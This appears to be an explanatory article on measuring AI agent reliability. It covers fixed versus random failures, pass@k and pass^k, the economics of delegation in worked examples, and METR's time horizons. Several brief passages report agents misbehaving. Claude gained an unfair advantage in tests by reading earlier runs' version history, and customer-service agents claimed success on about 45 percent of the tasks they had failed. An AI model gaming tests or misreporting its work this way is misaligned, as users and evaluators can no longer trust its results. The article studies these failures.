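# What an AI agent's average success rate hides: fixed failures, random failures and learning what to delegate

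## One average, several kinds of agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by reading files, running programs, searching the web or changing records in a database. People give agents whole tasks, such as fixing a bug in a program or rebooking a flight, and the agent takes many steps on its own. Developers and researchers usually summarize how good an agent is with one number, the share of test tasks it completes.

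An agent with an average success rate of 50 percent may solve the same half of its tasks every time and fail on the other half every time. A user who knows which half is which can then delegate the tasks it solves and keep the rest. Or the agent may have an even chance on every task, in which case no way of dividing the work helps, because whatever the user delegates will fail half the time. The average is the same in both cases, so a user can't work out from it which tasks to delegate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize accuracy scores partly because they cannot separate failure on a "fixed, identifiable subset of tasks" from unpredictable failure at the same rate. They write that only the first kind of failure lets people and agents split the tasks between them.

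### Tasks, runs and why they end differently

A task is a specified piece of work with a test for success. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, from a fresh start. An agent includes both a model and its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats the two as one unit. The same model in a different harness therefore counts as a different agent in testing.

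A grader decides whether a run succeeded. For code, the grader is usually a set of automatic tests. For a flight booking, it checks the database, since an agent can report that it has booked the flight when no reservation exists. Each run starts fresh because leftovers from one run can help or hurt the next. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic noticed Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier runs.

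Even from a fresh start, the same agent can solve a task on Monday and fail on it on Tuesday. The most familiar reason is sampling. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software picks one at random using those probabilities. The model reads its own earlier output, so one different token can change the rest of the run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared runs of coding agents token by token and found that they often diverge within the first few percent of the text.

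Users can reduce this randomness by lowering the "temperature" setting, but runs can still differ at zero, where the software always takes the most likely token. This happens because computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, traces the changing order mainly to how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which no single user controls, affects the order of the additions.

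Errors this small matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable, but that is common in models that reason at length. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one answer to a question, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another answer to the same question, it gave "have" 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent, and the two answers differed from that word on.

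Failures can also come from outside the model. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a test set-up that shut down an agent's workspace as soon as it exceeded its memory limit, so a brief spike could end a run that might otherwise have succeeded. The company's engineers also have the impression that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they have not measured this.

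When the work involves talking to a customer, the customer varies too. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents with a second language model playing the customer. This model gets the same instructions in every run but words its messages differently. The grader checks only whether the database ends in the one correct state and whether the agent gave the customer the information the task called for. Other tests use a language model as the grader, which may give different grades to the same work.

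### The per-task success probability

The result of a run is therefore partly a matter of chance. The per-task success probability, p, is the chance that a given agent succeeds on a given task in one run. It depends on the agent, the task and the test of success, so a new model, a different harness or a stricter grader can change p.

It can also differ enormously between tasks that look alike. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives p for three short programming problems and one version of Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. p was 0.9 for adding one to every number in a list, 0.17 for adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple scrambling of a text. A programmer might have guessed the order of the three, but probably not the size of the gaps.

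The aggregate success rate is the mean of p over the tasks, so it depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agent. In an example from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026), an agent has p = 0.2 on one kind of task, which makes up three quarters of the work, and p = 0.8 on another, which makes up the remaining quarter. Its aggregate rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, which is not its success rate on either kind. A user whose work had the opposite proportions would get 0.65 from the same agent.

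A failure is fixed when p is close to 0, so that the agent fails on almost every run, and random when p is well between 0 and 1, so that the agent solves the task on some runs and fails on others. The difference is one of degree. Someone who ran Codex ten times on the unscrambling problem would see no successes about 95 times in 100 and would reasonably call the failure fixed, although a hundred runs would have about a 39 percent chance of producing at least one correct program. Milletarì and Kundu warn more generally that zero observed successes do not prove that p is zero. A fixed failure may also have nothing to do with the agent's ability. In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model never succeeds over many runs, the usual cause is a broken task or grader.

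### Three agents with the same average

Three imaginary agents, each with an aggregate rate of 50 percent, show how much room the average leaves. The fixed-half agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. The coin-flip agent has an even chance on every task. The mixed agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has an even chance on the rest. With six tasks, their values of p are these:

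| | Fixed-half agent | Coin-flip agent | Mixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Task B | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Task C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Task D | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Task E | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Task F | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Aggregate rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| pass@3 | 50% | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| pass^3 | 50% | 12.5% | 37.5% |

The fixed-half agent's failures are all fixed, and the coin-flip agent's are all random. The mixed agent has both kinds. Over many runs, two thirds of its failures come from tasks E and F, where it never succeeds, and one third come from C and D, where another run might have succeeded.

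A tester who runs each task once will find it hard to tell the three apart, since each solves about three tasks out of six. The last two rows of the table come from repeating the tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) used pass@k for programs translated from pseudocode, and Chen and colleagues gave it the form that is now standard. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work that has to go right every time.

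For a single task and independent runs the formulas are short. All k runs fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = p^k.$$

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p, so their averages across tasks equal the aggregate success rate. At k = 3, a task with p = 0.5 has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent and a pass^3 of 0.5³ = 12.5 percent, and these are also the coin-flip agent's averages. A task with p = 1 scores 100 percent on both measures and a task with p = 0 scores 0 percent, so the fixed-half agent stays at 50 percent however often the tester repeats the tasks. For the mixed agent, pass@3 is the mean of 100, 87.5 and 0 percent, and pass^3 is the mean of 100, 12.5 and 0 percent.

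Pass@k and pass^k have to be calculated for each task before averaging across tasks. Popular explanations come close to putting the aggregate success rate straight into the formulas instead. Anthropic's guide illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of its runs and so passes three in a row with a chance of 0.75³, or about 42 percent. That is right for one task, or for an agent with p = 0.75 on every task. But an agent that always solves three quarters of its tasks and never the rest also succeeds on 75 percent of its runs, and its pass^3 is 75 percent. The same guide describes pass@k as nearing 100 percent and pass^k as falling to 0 by k = 10. This is true of the coin-flip agent, but the mixed agent's pass@k levels off near 67 percent and its pass^k near 33 percent, and neither measure changes with k for the fixed-half agent.

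Testers do not know p and have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If c out of n runs of a task succeeded, the standard method looks at every possible choice of k runs from the n and counts how many choices qualify:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\^{}}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

If an agent succeeds in three of five runs and k = 3, there are ten ways to choose three runs. Only one choice consists entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 10 percent. Only two runs failed, so every choice contains a success and the estimate of pass@3 is 100 percent. Putting the observed rate of 0.6 into the simple formulas would give 21.6 and 93.6 percent. Milletarì and Kundu explain that the simple formula overestimates pass^k on average because, once raised to a power, an observed rate that is too high by chance increases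 the estimate more than a rate that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

A user should choose between the two measures based on whether they can recognise a good result. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting someone who already has the tests pick the best of k attempts. A programmer with a good set of tests can do this, and has an 87.5 percent chance of getting at least one success from the coin-flip agent in three attempts. A customer who wants a refund can't pick the best of several attempts, so every run counts and a random failure does as much damage as a fixed one.

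### Whether a failure repeats, shows itself or could have been foreseen

A failure in a "fixed, identifiable subset" is both repeatable and identifiable, but a failure can recur on every run without the user being able to identify it. "Identifiable" might also mean identifiable before a trial or only after one. There are therefore three separate questions about any failure: whether it repeats, whether a user can find that out by trying, and whether the user could have foreseen it from the task.

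Whether a failure repeats depends on the agent and the task, and anyone with a grader and enough runs can investigate it. Whether trying the agent reveals this also depends on the user, who must be able to tell a good result from a bad one, tolerate a failed attempt, and have some later use for the lesson. If an agent drops the same exception every time it summarises a long contract, the failure is fixed, but a user who never reads the contract will not find it however many times they run the agent. How much one trial teaches also depends on the kind of agent. With the fixed-half agent, a single run is enough to learn whether it can do a task, while a single run of the coin-flip agent teaches the user almost nothing about how the next one will go.

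A foreseeable failure is one that a user could have predicted from the task before any run. Some fixed failures are foreseeable. For example, an agent with no access to the payroll system can't correct a salary. Other fixed failures are hard to predict from the task. Anthropic describes a test task that asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model, to data. Some models start by installing a large collection of standard software. Under a tight memory limit, the workspace runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution, although a lighter method that doesn't need the software would have stayed within the limit. A model that always starts this way will always fail under that limit. One run would expose the problem, but a user who reads only the task has no reason to expect it.

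When failures are random, a user can at best learn from experience how often a certain kind of request fails. Knowing that it fails half the time, for example, helps the user decide whether to check the result, but the user still can't predict which runs will fail.

Being able to predict an agent's failures matters most when tasks never repeat. Suppose every task is new, the user cannot tell which half it belongs to, and the result of one task does not help predict the next. The fixed-half agent then fails on half of its tasks in no pattern the user can detect, and the user is no better off than with the coin-flip agent. Its regularity is useful only when tasks recur or when the user can predict future failures from past ones.

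## A user tries each agent: a worked example

A user has 100 different tasks, and each one comes up once a month for ten months. Each month the user can do a task personally, which counts as 0, or delegate it to one of the three imaginary agents. If the agent succeeds, the user gains 1. If it fails, the user loses 2, because nobody notices the failure until it has done harm, such as a refund going to the wrong customer or a client reading the wrong figure. The user finds out about the failure by the end of the month, before the same task comes up again.

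Delegating a task with success probability p is therefore worth, on average,

$$p \times 1 - (1-p) \times 2 = 3p - 2,$$

which is positive only if p is above 2/3. The threshold rises with the cost of a failure. For a cost of L it is L/(1 + L), so a failure that cost 9 would call for an agent that succeeds more than 90 percent of the time.

A user who delegates everything every month loses 0.5 per run with any of the three agents, or 500 over the 1,000 runs. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) makes the same kind of comparison, with an outside option worth 0. Gans uses the term "blind users" for people who know only an AI's average quality. They should adopt the AI only if its average payoff is positive, so a blind user would turn down all three agents.

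Real agents often fail without anyone noticing in time. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer-service agents told customers with what the database recorded. The agents claimed to have done the job in 45 percent of the airline tasks they failed and 47 percent of the retail tasks they failed. The figure was 3 percent for telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently.

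### What the user learns from one success

In the first month the user delegates everything, and about 50 tasks succeed whichever agent the user tries. Results over the next nine months depend on whether a task that succeeded once will succeed again.

If the user picks a task at random, the chance that its first run succeeds is the mean of p over the tasks, written E[p]. The chance that its first two runs both succeed is the mean of p². Dividing one by the other gives the chance of a second success after a first:

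$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{one success}) = \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]}.$$

This is pass^2 divided by the aggregate success rate, so a user can work it out for any agent whose developer publishes both.

For the fixed-half agent, p² is 1 on half the tasks and 0 on the rest, so the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1. For the coin-flip agent, it is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, the same as before the trial. For the mixed agent, the mean of p² is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.417, and the ratio is 0.83. Counting tasks gives the same answer. About 33 of the mixed agent's 50 successes come from tasks it always solves, and about 17 from tasks it has an even chance of solving. In the second month, all 33 succeed again and so do about half of the 17, or roughly 42 out of 50 in total.

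The more p varies between tasks, the more a trial teaches the user. Since E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p), where Var(p) is the variance of p, one success raises the chance of another from E[p] to E[p] + Var(p)/E[p]. In *The Retry Tax*, Huang (2026) derives the matching formula for failures: one failure lowers the chance of success to E[p] − Var(p)/(1 − E[p]). After a failure, the next run succeeds with probability 0 for the fixed-half agent, 0.17 for the mixed agent and 0.5 for the coin-flip agent, whose p doesn't vary.

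With a threshold of 2/3, one success is enough to justify continuing to delegate a task to either the fixed-half agent or the mixed agent, though the mixed agent clears the threshold by less. If a failure cost more than 5, the threshold would be above 0.83, and the user would want to see a second success from the mixed agent, which would raise its chance of succeeding again to 0.9.

### Ten months of delegation

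Suppose the user delegates every task in the first month and afterwards only the tasks that succeeded. With any of the agents, the first month brings 50 successes and 50 failures, for a loss of 50. Over the remaining nine months, the user delegates the 50 tasks that worked, for 450 runs. The fixed-half agent succeeds on all 450 and ends at +400. The coin-flip agent loses 0.5 per run on average, or 225 over the nine months, and ends at −275. The mixed agent succeeds on 83% of the runs, so it gains 3 × 0.83 − 2 = 0.5 per run on average and ends at +175.

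| How the user delegates | Fixed-half agent | Coin-flip agent | Mixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, every month | −500 | −500 | −500 |
| Everything once, then whatever worked | +400 | −275 | +175 |
| Each task until its first failure | +400 | −100 | +233 |
| Only tasks with p above 2/3, with p known in advance | +500 | 0 | +333 |

The third row describes a user who keeps watching after the first month. With the mixed agent, a failure on a task that had worked before shows that the agent has an even chance on that task, so the user should drop it. A user who follows the same rule with the coin-flip agent drops a typical task after two runs, at an average loss of 1 per task.

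The last row shows the best possible result for each agent. A user who knows they have the coin-flip agent should delegate nothing, because the resulting 0 is better than the result of any plan that involves trying it. The last two rows differ by about 100 for each agent, which is what the user loses by learning from experience what to delegate. The fixed-half agent then makes up for this loss with work worth 500 and the mixed agent with work worth 333, but the coin-flip agent never makes up for any of it.

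A user who doesn't know which agent they have will get a strong hint in the second month. The 50 tasks that worked the first time all work again with the fixed-half agent, but only about 42 do with the mixed agent and about 25 with the coin-flip agent. A user who sees 25 failures and stops delegating altogether has lost 75.

A trial also needs enough later runs to pay for itself. At these prices, under the plan in the second row, trying the fixed-half agent loses money on a task that comes up once, breaks even on one that comes up twice, and makes a profit at three times or more. The mixed agent, which is the closest of the three to what the research group METR has measured in real agents, needs one more repetition.

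### When the user sees failures at once

The next case changes one assumption. The user can now check every result before anything depends on it, as a programmer with a good set of tests can. Each attempt, including the check, takes 0.1 from the user. A failed attempt loses nothing more, and the user can run the agent again.

On a task with success probability p, the average number of attempts until the first success is 1/p. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) therefore divides the cost of one attempt by p to get the expected cost of a correct result. For the coin-flip agent, this cost is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so each task yields 0.8 on average, and with enough retries the agent solves them all. For the fixed-half agent, the cost is 0.1 on half of the tasks and infinite on the other half. A user who drops a task after one failure gains 0.9 on each task the agent can solve and loses 0.1 on each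 of the others, for an average of 0.4. This reverses the ranking, as the coin-flip agent, which lost the user 275, is now worth twice as much per task as the fixed-half agent, which earned 400.

The fixed-half agent does a little better if the user remembers which tasks it failed and skips them from the second month on. Its ten-month total is then +445, compared with +800 for the coin-flip agent.

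With the mixed agent, the user has to decide when to give up, since a task that has just failed may be one that the agent never solves. Under Huang's rule, another attempt is worth making if its cost, divided by its chance of success, is no more than the value of a success. After one failure, the mixed agent's next attempt has a 1 in 6 chance, so an extra success costs 0.6. After two failures, the chance is 1 in 10 and an extra success costs 1, exactly what it is worth. After three, the chance is 1 in 18 and the cost is 1.8, more than a success is worth. If a task comes up only once, the user should therefore stop after two or three attempts, and the average yield is 0.43. If the task will come up nine more times, learning that the agent can do it is worth far more, and the user should make up to six attempts in the first month before giving up. The mixed agent's total is then about +540.

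Huang also proves a more general result about retries. If every attempt costs the same and the runs of each task are independent, retrying raises the average cost of a completed task whenever p differs between tasks, and leaves it unchanged if p is the same for all of them. In Huang's example, half of the tasks have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1. Allowing a second attempt raises the share of completed tasks from 50 to 59 percent, but it also raises the cost per completed task from 2 attempts to about 2.5. Most of the easy tasks succeed on the first attempt, so most of the money spent on retries goes to the hard ones. If every task has p = 0.5, a second attempt raises completion from 50 to 75 percent and the cost stays at 2 attempts.

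Real agents have enough fixed failures that their average success rates overstate how much retrying helps. Huang reanalysed repeated runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, on 500 software-repair tasks. It completed 59.7 percent of them in one attempt and 70.0 percent in up to four, whereas an agent with p = 0.597 on every task would have reached 97 percent. The average cost of a completed task rose from $0.70 to $1.32, and each extra task completed on the fourth attempt cost about $10. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a similar case from mathematics. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, has an average success rate of 27 percent on a set of 128 problems. Ten attempts would solve 96 percent of them if all were equally hard, but only 61 percent given the success rates measured for each problem, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

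### How good the checking has to be

Random failures are better when the user can check the agent's work easily and reliably, because a retry fixes them. If checking is hard, or the user discovers failures too late, fixed failures are better, because the user is caught out by each one only once and then avoids it.

Let a be the cost of an attempt and its check, as a fraction of what a success is worth. Over ten months, the coin-flip agent completes 1,000 pieces of work in about 2,000 attempts, for a net value of 1,000 − 2,000a. The fixed-half agent completes 500 in about 550 attempts, for a net value of 500 − 550a. The coin-flip agent is therefore worth more as long as a is below about 0.34.

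Now suppose the cost is 0.1 again, but the check is unsound and passes a share f of the failed results. Each failure that passes loses the user 2, and the user discovers it at the end of the month. One attempt by the coin-flip agent is then worth 0.5 − 2 × 0.5f − 0.1 = 0.4 − f on average, and the user needs an average of 2/(1 + f) attempts to get a result that passes. The yield per task is the product of these, and it falls from 0.8 with a perfect check to 0.33 when a fifth of the failures pass. The fixed-half agent's ten-month total falls only from 445 to 425, because each task it fails at can pass the check at most once before the user drops that task. The two agents have equal totals when f is about 15 percent.

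More attempts can't make up for a poor check. Iyengar proves that, as the user makes more attempts at any one task, the chance of ending up with a correct result levels off at the share of accepted results that are correct. On a task that the agent never solves, that share is zero, so more attempts only make the user more likely to accept a wrong result. If the check passes 15 percent of wrong results, ten attempts at such a task have an 80 percent chance of producing a wrong result that passes.

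Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in language models that write short programs. Their payoffs resemble those of the example: 1 for a correct program, 0 if no program passes, and a penalty for a faulty program that passes. They used a basic set of tests as the check and a much larger set to determine which programs were correct. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even though the calculation treated attempts as free. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. The models solved the easy problems early, and further attempts at the hard ones increasingly produced faulty programs that passed.

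Outside programming, it can be hard to find a check that is both quick and reliable. Advani had language models read the records of customer-service conversations and judge whether the agent had done its job. None scored above 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a model of workers who choose how carefully to check an AI's output, assumes that a quick look catches the obvious errors and that catching the rest requires recalculation, outside sources or an expert. Checking for those remaining errors may take as much work as doing the task.

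Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between agents whose work a person reviews and agents that act unattended. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts unattended. By the arithmetic in the worked example, leaving such an agent unchecked is acceptable only if a failure does less than nine times as much harm as a success does good.

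### When every task is new

In this version, the payoffs are the original ones, with failures that come to light too late, but the user has 1,000 different tasks that each come up once instead of 100 recurring ones. Trying the agent on a task teaches the user only about that task, which will never return, so the user loses an average of 0.5 per task delegated to the fixed-half agent, the same as with the coin-flip agent.

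Retries, however, don't depend on tasks coming back, because the repetition happens within a single task. With immediate checking at 0.1 per attempt, the coin-flip agent still yields 0.8 per new task and the fixed-half agent 0.4.

Without such a check, the user can profit from the fixed-half agent only by reading a task and predicting whether the agent can do it. Suppose the user predicts correctly for 80 percent of the tasks the agent can do and 80 percent of the tasks it can't. The user then delegates 400 of the 500 tasks that will succeed and 100 of the 500 that will fail. The result is 400 − 200 = +200, or +0.4 per delegated task. A user who was right less than two thirds of the time would lose money.

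The user's total also depends on which mistakes they make, since delegating a task that fails loses 2, while holding back a task that would have succeeded forgoes only 1. An overconfident user who delegates all 500 of the good tasks and 200 of the bad ones is also right 80 percent of the time but earns only +100. A cautious user who delegates 300 good tasks and no bad ones is right equally often and earns +300.

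Skill at reading tasks doesn't help with the coin-flip agent. The best possible forecaster would correctly predict the outcome of every run by the fixed-half agent, 83 percent of runs by the mixed agent and 50 percent of runs by the coin-flip agent. Repeatable failures make good prediction possible, but a user still has to know the agent to predict well. The user who earns +200 has the same fixed-half agent as a newcomer who guesses at random and loses 0.5 per delegated task, but knows more about it.

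Part of that knowledge could come from the agent itself, if it reported low confidence on the tasks it was going to fail. Rabanser and colleagues call this predictability and measure it separately from consistency between runs. In Gans's model, a user with a noisy signal of the AI's reliability on a given task does better than a user with no signal and worse than one who can see the reliability exactly. The fixed-half agent's totals over the 1,000 new tasks follow the same order: −500 for a user who delegates without predictions, +200 with predictions that are right 80 percent of the time, and +500 with perfect ones.

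### What the example leaves out

The three agents never change, but developers update real ones. Suppose that an update after the fifth month keeps the fixed-half agent's average at 50 percent but changes which half of the tasks it can do, and the new half is unrelated to the old one. By then the user has earned 150. If they go on delegating the same 50 tasks, about half of these now fail, and the ten-month total is only +25. Testing every task again in the sixth month would raise the total to +300. The aggregate success rate is the same before and after the update, so the user can't detect the change from it.

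The user in the example also never changes the request. A real user whose agent fails might explain the task differently, supply a missing file or split the work into parts. A failure that recurs on every run of one request may disappear when the request changes, so a user who drops a task after one failure may be giving up too early. Huang's results also cover only retries that start again from the same request, without this kind of feedback.

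Retrying is safe in the example because a failed attempt does no harm. Over the ten months, the coin-flip agent makes about 1,000 failed attempts to get its 1,000 successes, while the fixed-half agent makes only 50 failed attempts. If an agent sends messages or changes records as it works, some of the harm from a failed attempt happens before the result is checked. An average harm of about 0.37 per failed attempt would put the fixed-half agent ahead again.

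Finally, every failure in the example loses the user the same amount. Rabanser and colleagues contrast a harmless formatting error with the deletion of files, but a success rate counts both as one failure. If one of the fixed-half agent's 50 failures lost the user 400 instead of 2, it would wipe out almost all of the gain of 400. A user who tries everything once is certain to run into that failure, so tasks with that much at stake don't belong in the trial. Users may also be slow to discover the worst failures. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of agents to rate different kinds of failure, and the kinds they rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice.

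## METR's two-hour tasks: a third always, a third never, a third sometimes

GPT-5, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, closely resembles the mixed agent of the worked example. METR, a research nonprofit, runs agents several times on each of its test tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. On tasks that take a skilled person around two hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR published these rough figures to explain its best-known measure, the time horizon.

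### From runs to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that an agent completes half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours.

METR first times people to measure how long a task is. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them the same instructions as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) The 170 tasks in the original suite ranged from picking a script out of a list of file names, which takes seconds, to software tasks of up to 30 hours. One eight-hour task was to speed up a program that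 tests trading strategies. METR had to estimate the length of 21 of the tasks.

Kwa and colleagues then ran each agent about eight times per task. METR now uses six runs. A program scores each run. If the score is a number rather than pass or fail, METR counts the run as a success when it scores above a threshold based on human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve to all the runs of one agent. Kwa and colleagues use a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, which can be written as

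$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50 percent. The fitting procedure chooses the h and β that best match the agent's successes and failures.

METR put GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. These figures imply a β of about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 58 percent chance of completing a 90-minute task and a 44 percent chance of completing a three-hour task.

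This last step discards the difference between fixed and random failures, as any average does. If an agent attempts two equally long and equally weighted tasks six times each and succeeds in six of the twelve runs, the fitted curve is the same whether it succeeded every time on one task and never on the other, or three times on each. Only the margin of error differs, because Kwa and colleagues calculate it by repeatedly resampling tasks as well as runs.

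The horizon depends very little on which tasks an agent solves. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) recovered METR's upward trend using only each model's overall success rate, the list of task lengths and a fixed slope.

### Half of the tasks or half of the runs

A two-hour horizon could mean that an agent can do half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has an even chance of completing each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, puts the answer "somewhere in between". In its example, which covers tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent always succeeds on a third of the tasks, never succeeds on another third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest.

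Differences in length within that band explain very little of the split. If a task's chance of success depended only on its length, it would fall from 58 percent for the shortest tasks in the band to 44 percent for the longest. Six runs of a task with a chance in that range would all succeed or all fail less than 5 percent of the time. GPT-5's six runs did so on about two thirds of the tasks.

The agreement between runs, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, puts a number on this. It is the share of all the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks:

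$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{E[p]\,(1-E[p])}.$$

Agreement is 0 for the coin-flip agent and 1 for the fixed-half agent. If GPT-5's chance of success, p, is 1 on a third of the tasks, 0 on another third and 0.5 on the rest, the variance of p is 0.167. Dividing that by 0.5 × 0.5 gives an agreement of 0.67.

METR doesn't report how often GPT-5 succeeded on each task in the middle third, and the agreement depends on those counts. With six runs per task, the standard estimate of pass^2 gives an agreement of 0.60 if GPT-5 succeeded exactly three times on every task in that third, and 0.78 if it succeeded once on half of them and five times on the other half. In either case, most of the variation in GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks came from differences between tasks rather than chance differences between runs. A user who notes which tasks worked should do about as well as the user of the mixed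 agent did.

### Ord's half-life

Why should longer tasks be harder at all? Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposes a simple mechanism. A long task consists of many steps, and failing at any one of them ruins the whole. If the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human working time, success declines with length in the way a radioactive substance decays:

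$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

The 50 percent horizon h is then the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord infers that if agents fail this way, they must be poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

For GPT-5, the two formulas give these chances of success:

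| Length of task | METR's logistic curve | Ord's half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 90 minutes | 58% | 63% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 3 hours | 44% | 40% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

Ord compared the two curves by eye on six older agents and judged that they fit about equally well overall. The half-life curve has one fewer parameter, which Ord counts in its favour. It predicts that the 80 percent horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Ord considered, the measured horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord judged to be within the margin of error. GPT-5's ratio is lower, at 0.18. But METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so these ratios are weak evidence about how success rates actually fall as tasks get longer.

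The split into thirds is a harder test of the assumption that an agent has a single half-life. Under that assumption, an agent has the same chance of success on all tasks of the same length, and that chance is 50 percent when the tasks are as long as its horizon. GPT-5's chance of success would fall from 63 percent on 90-minute tasks to 40 percent on three-hour tasks. In that range, six runs would all succeed or all fail on at most 7 percent of tasks. METR found that they did so on about two thirds, roughly ten times as many.

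Ord's evidence, however, is success rates averaged over many tasks, and fixed failures can produce the same averages as random ones. Suppose that every minute of work has a small, constant chance of containing a step that the agent can never do. Longer tasks are then more likely to contain one. At a certain length, half of the tasks contain such a step and always fail, while the rest always succeed. The average success rate falls along exactly the same half-life curve, although no failure is random. The curve therefore can't show whether the risk of failure arises on each run or is settled when the task is set.

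Combining the two mechanisms doesn't produce thirds either if the risk of a random slip is the same everywhere. If a third of the tasks contain an impossible step and the average success rate is 50 percent, the agent must have a 75 percent chance of success on each run of the others. It would then succeed on all six runs for only about 12 percent of all the tasks. For that share to reach a third, some tasks must have a much lower risk of a slip than others of the same length.

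The remaining way to keep Ord's formula is to give each task its own half-life. Ord suggests something similar for people, whose success rate falls more slowly with task length than a single half-life predicts. A group of people with different half-lives would show this pattern even if each person's risk were constant. For tasks, the half-lives would have to vary widely. A two-hour task would need a half-life of 12 hours or more to give an agent at least an even chance of succeeding in all six runs, and less than about 40 minutes to give it at least an even chance of failing all six.

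This version can also be roughly checked. If the risk on each task is constant, two successful runs of a two-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a four-hour task with the same risk per minute. Pass^2 at one length should therefore equal the plain success rate at twice that length, provided that longer tasks have the same mix of risks. The thirds imply a pass^2 of about 42 percent, while GPT-5's success rate at twice its horizon is 36 percent on METR's curve. A handful of tasks could account for that gap. The split is compatible with Ord's mechanism, but not with each agent having a single half-life for every task.

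The difference matters to anyone who needs high reliability. Ord's formula puts the 99 percent horizon at about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon, or two minutes for GPT-5. A user who relied on the formula would delegate almost nothing. Yet GPT-5 succeeded on every run of a third of the tasks in a band around two hours. Six successes on a task can't establish 99 percent reliability, but they suggest that a user can achieve more by choosing the right tasks than by choosing short ones.

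### Tasks with the wrong length

Some of the split may come from errors in the human times. A "two-hour" task that really takes 20 minutes would look like one the agent always solves, and one that really takes a day would look like one it never solves. On a set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 percent of the 228 tasks in the current suite have no valid human timing and rely on an expert's estimate.

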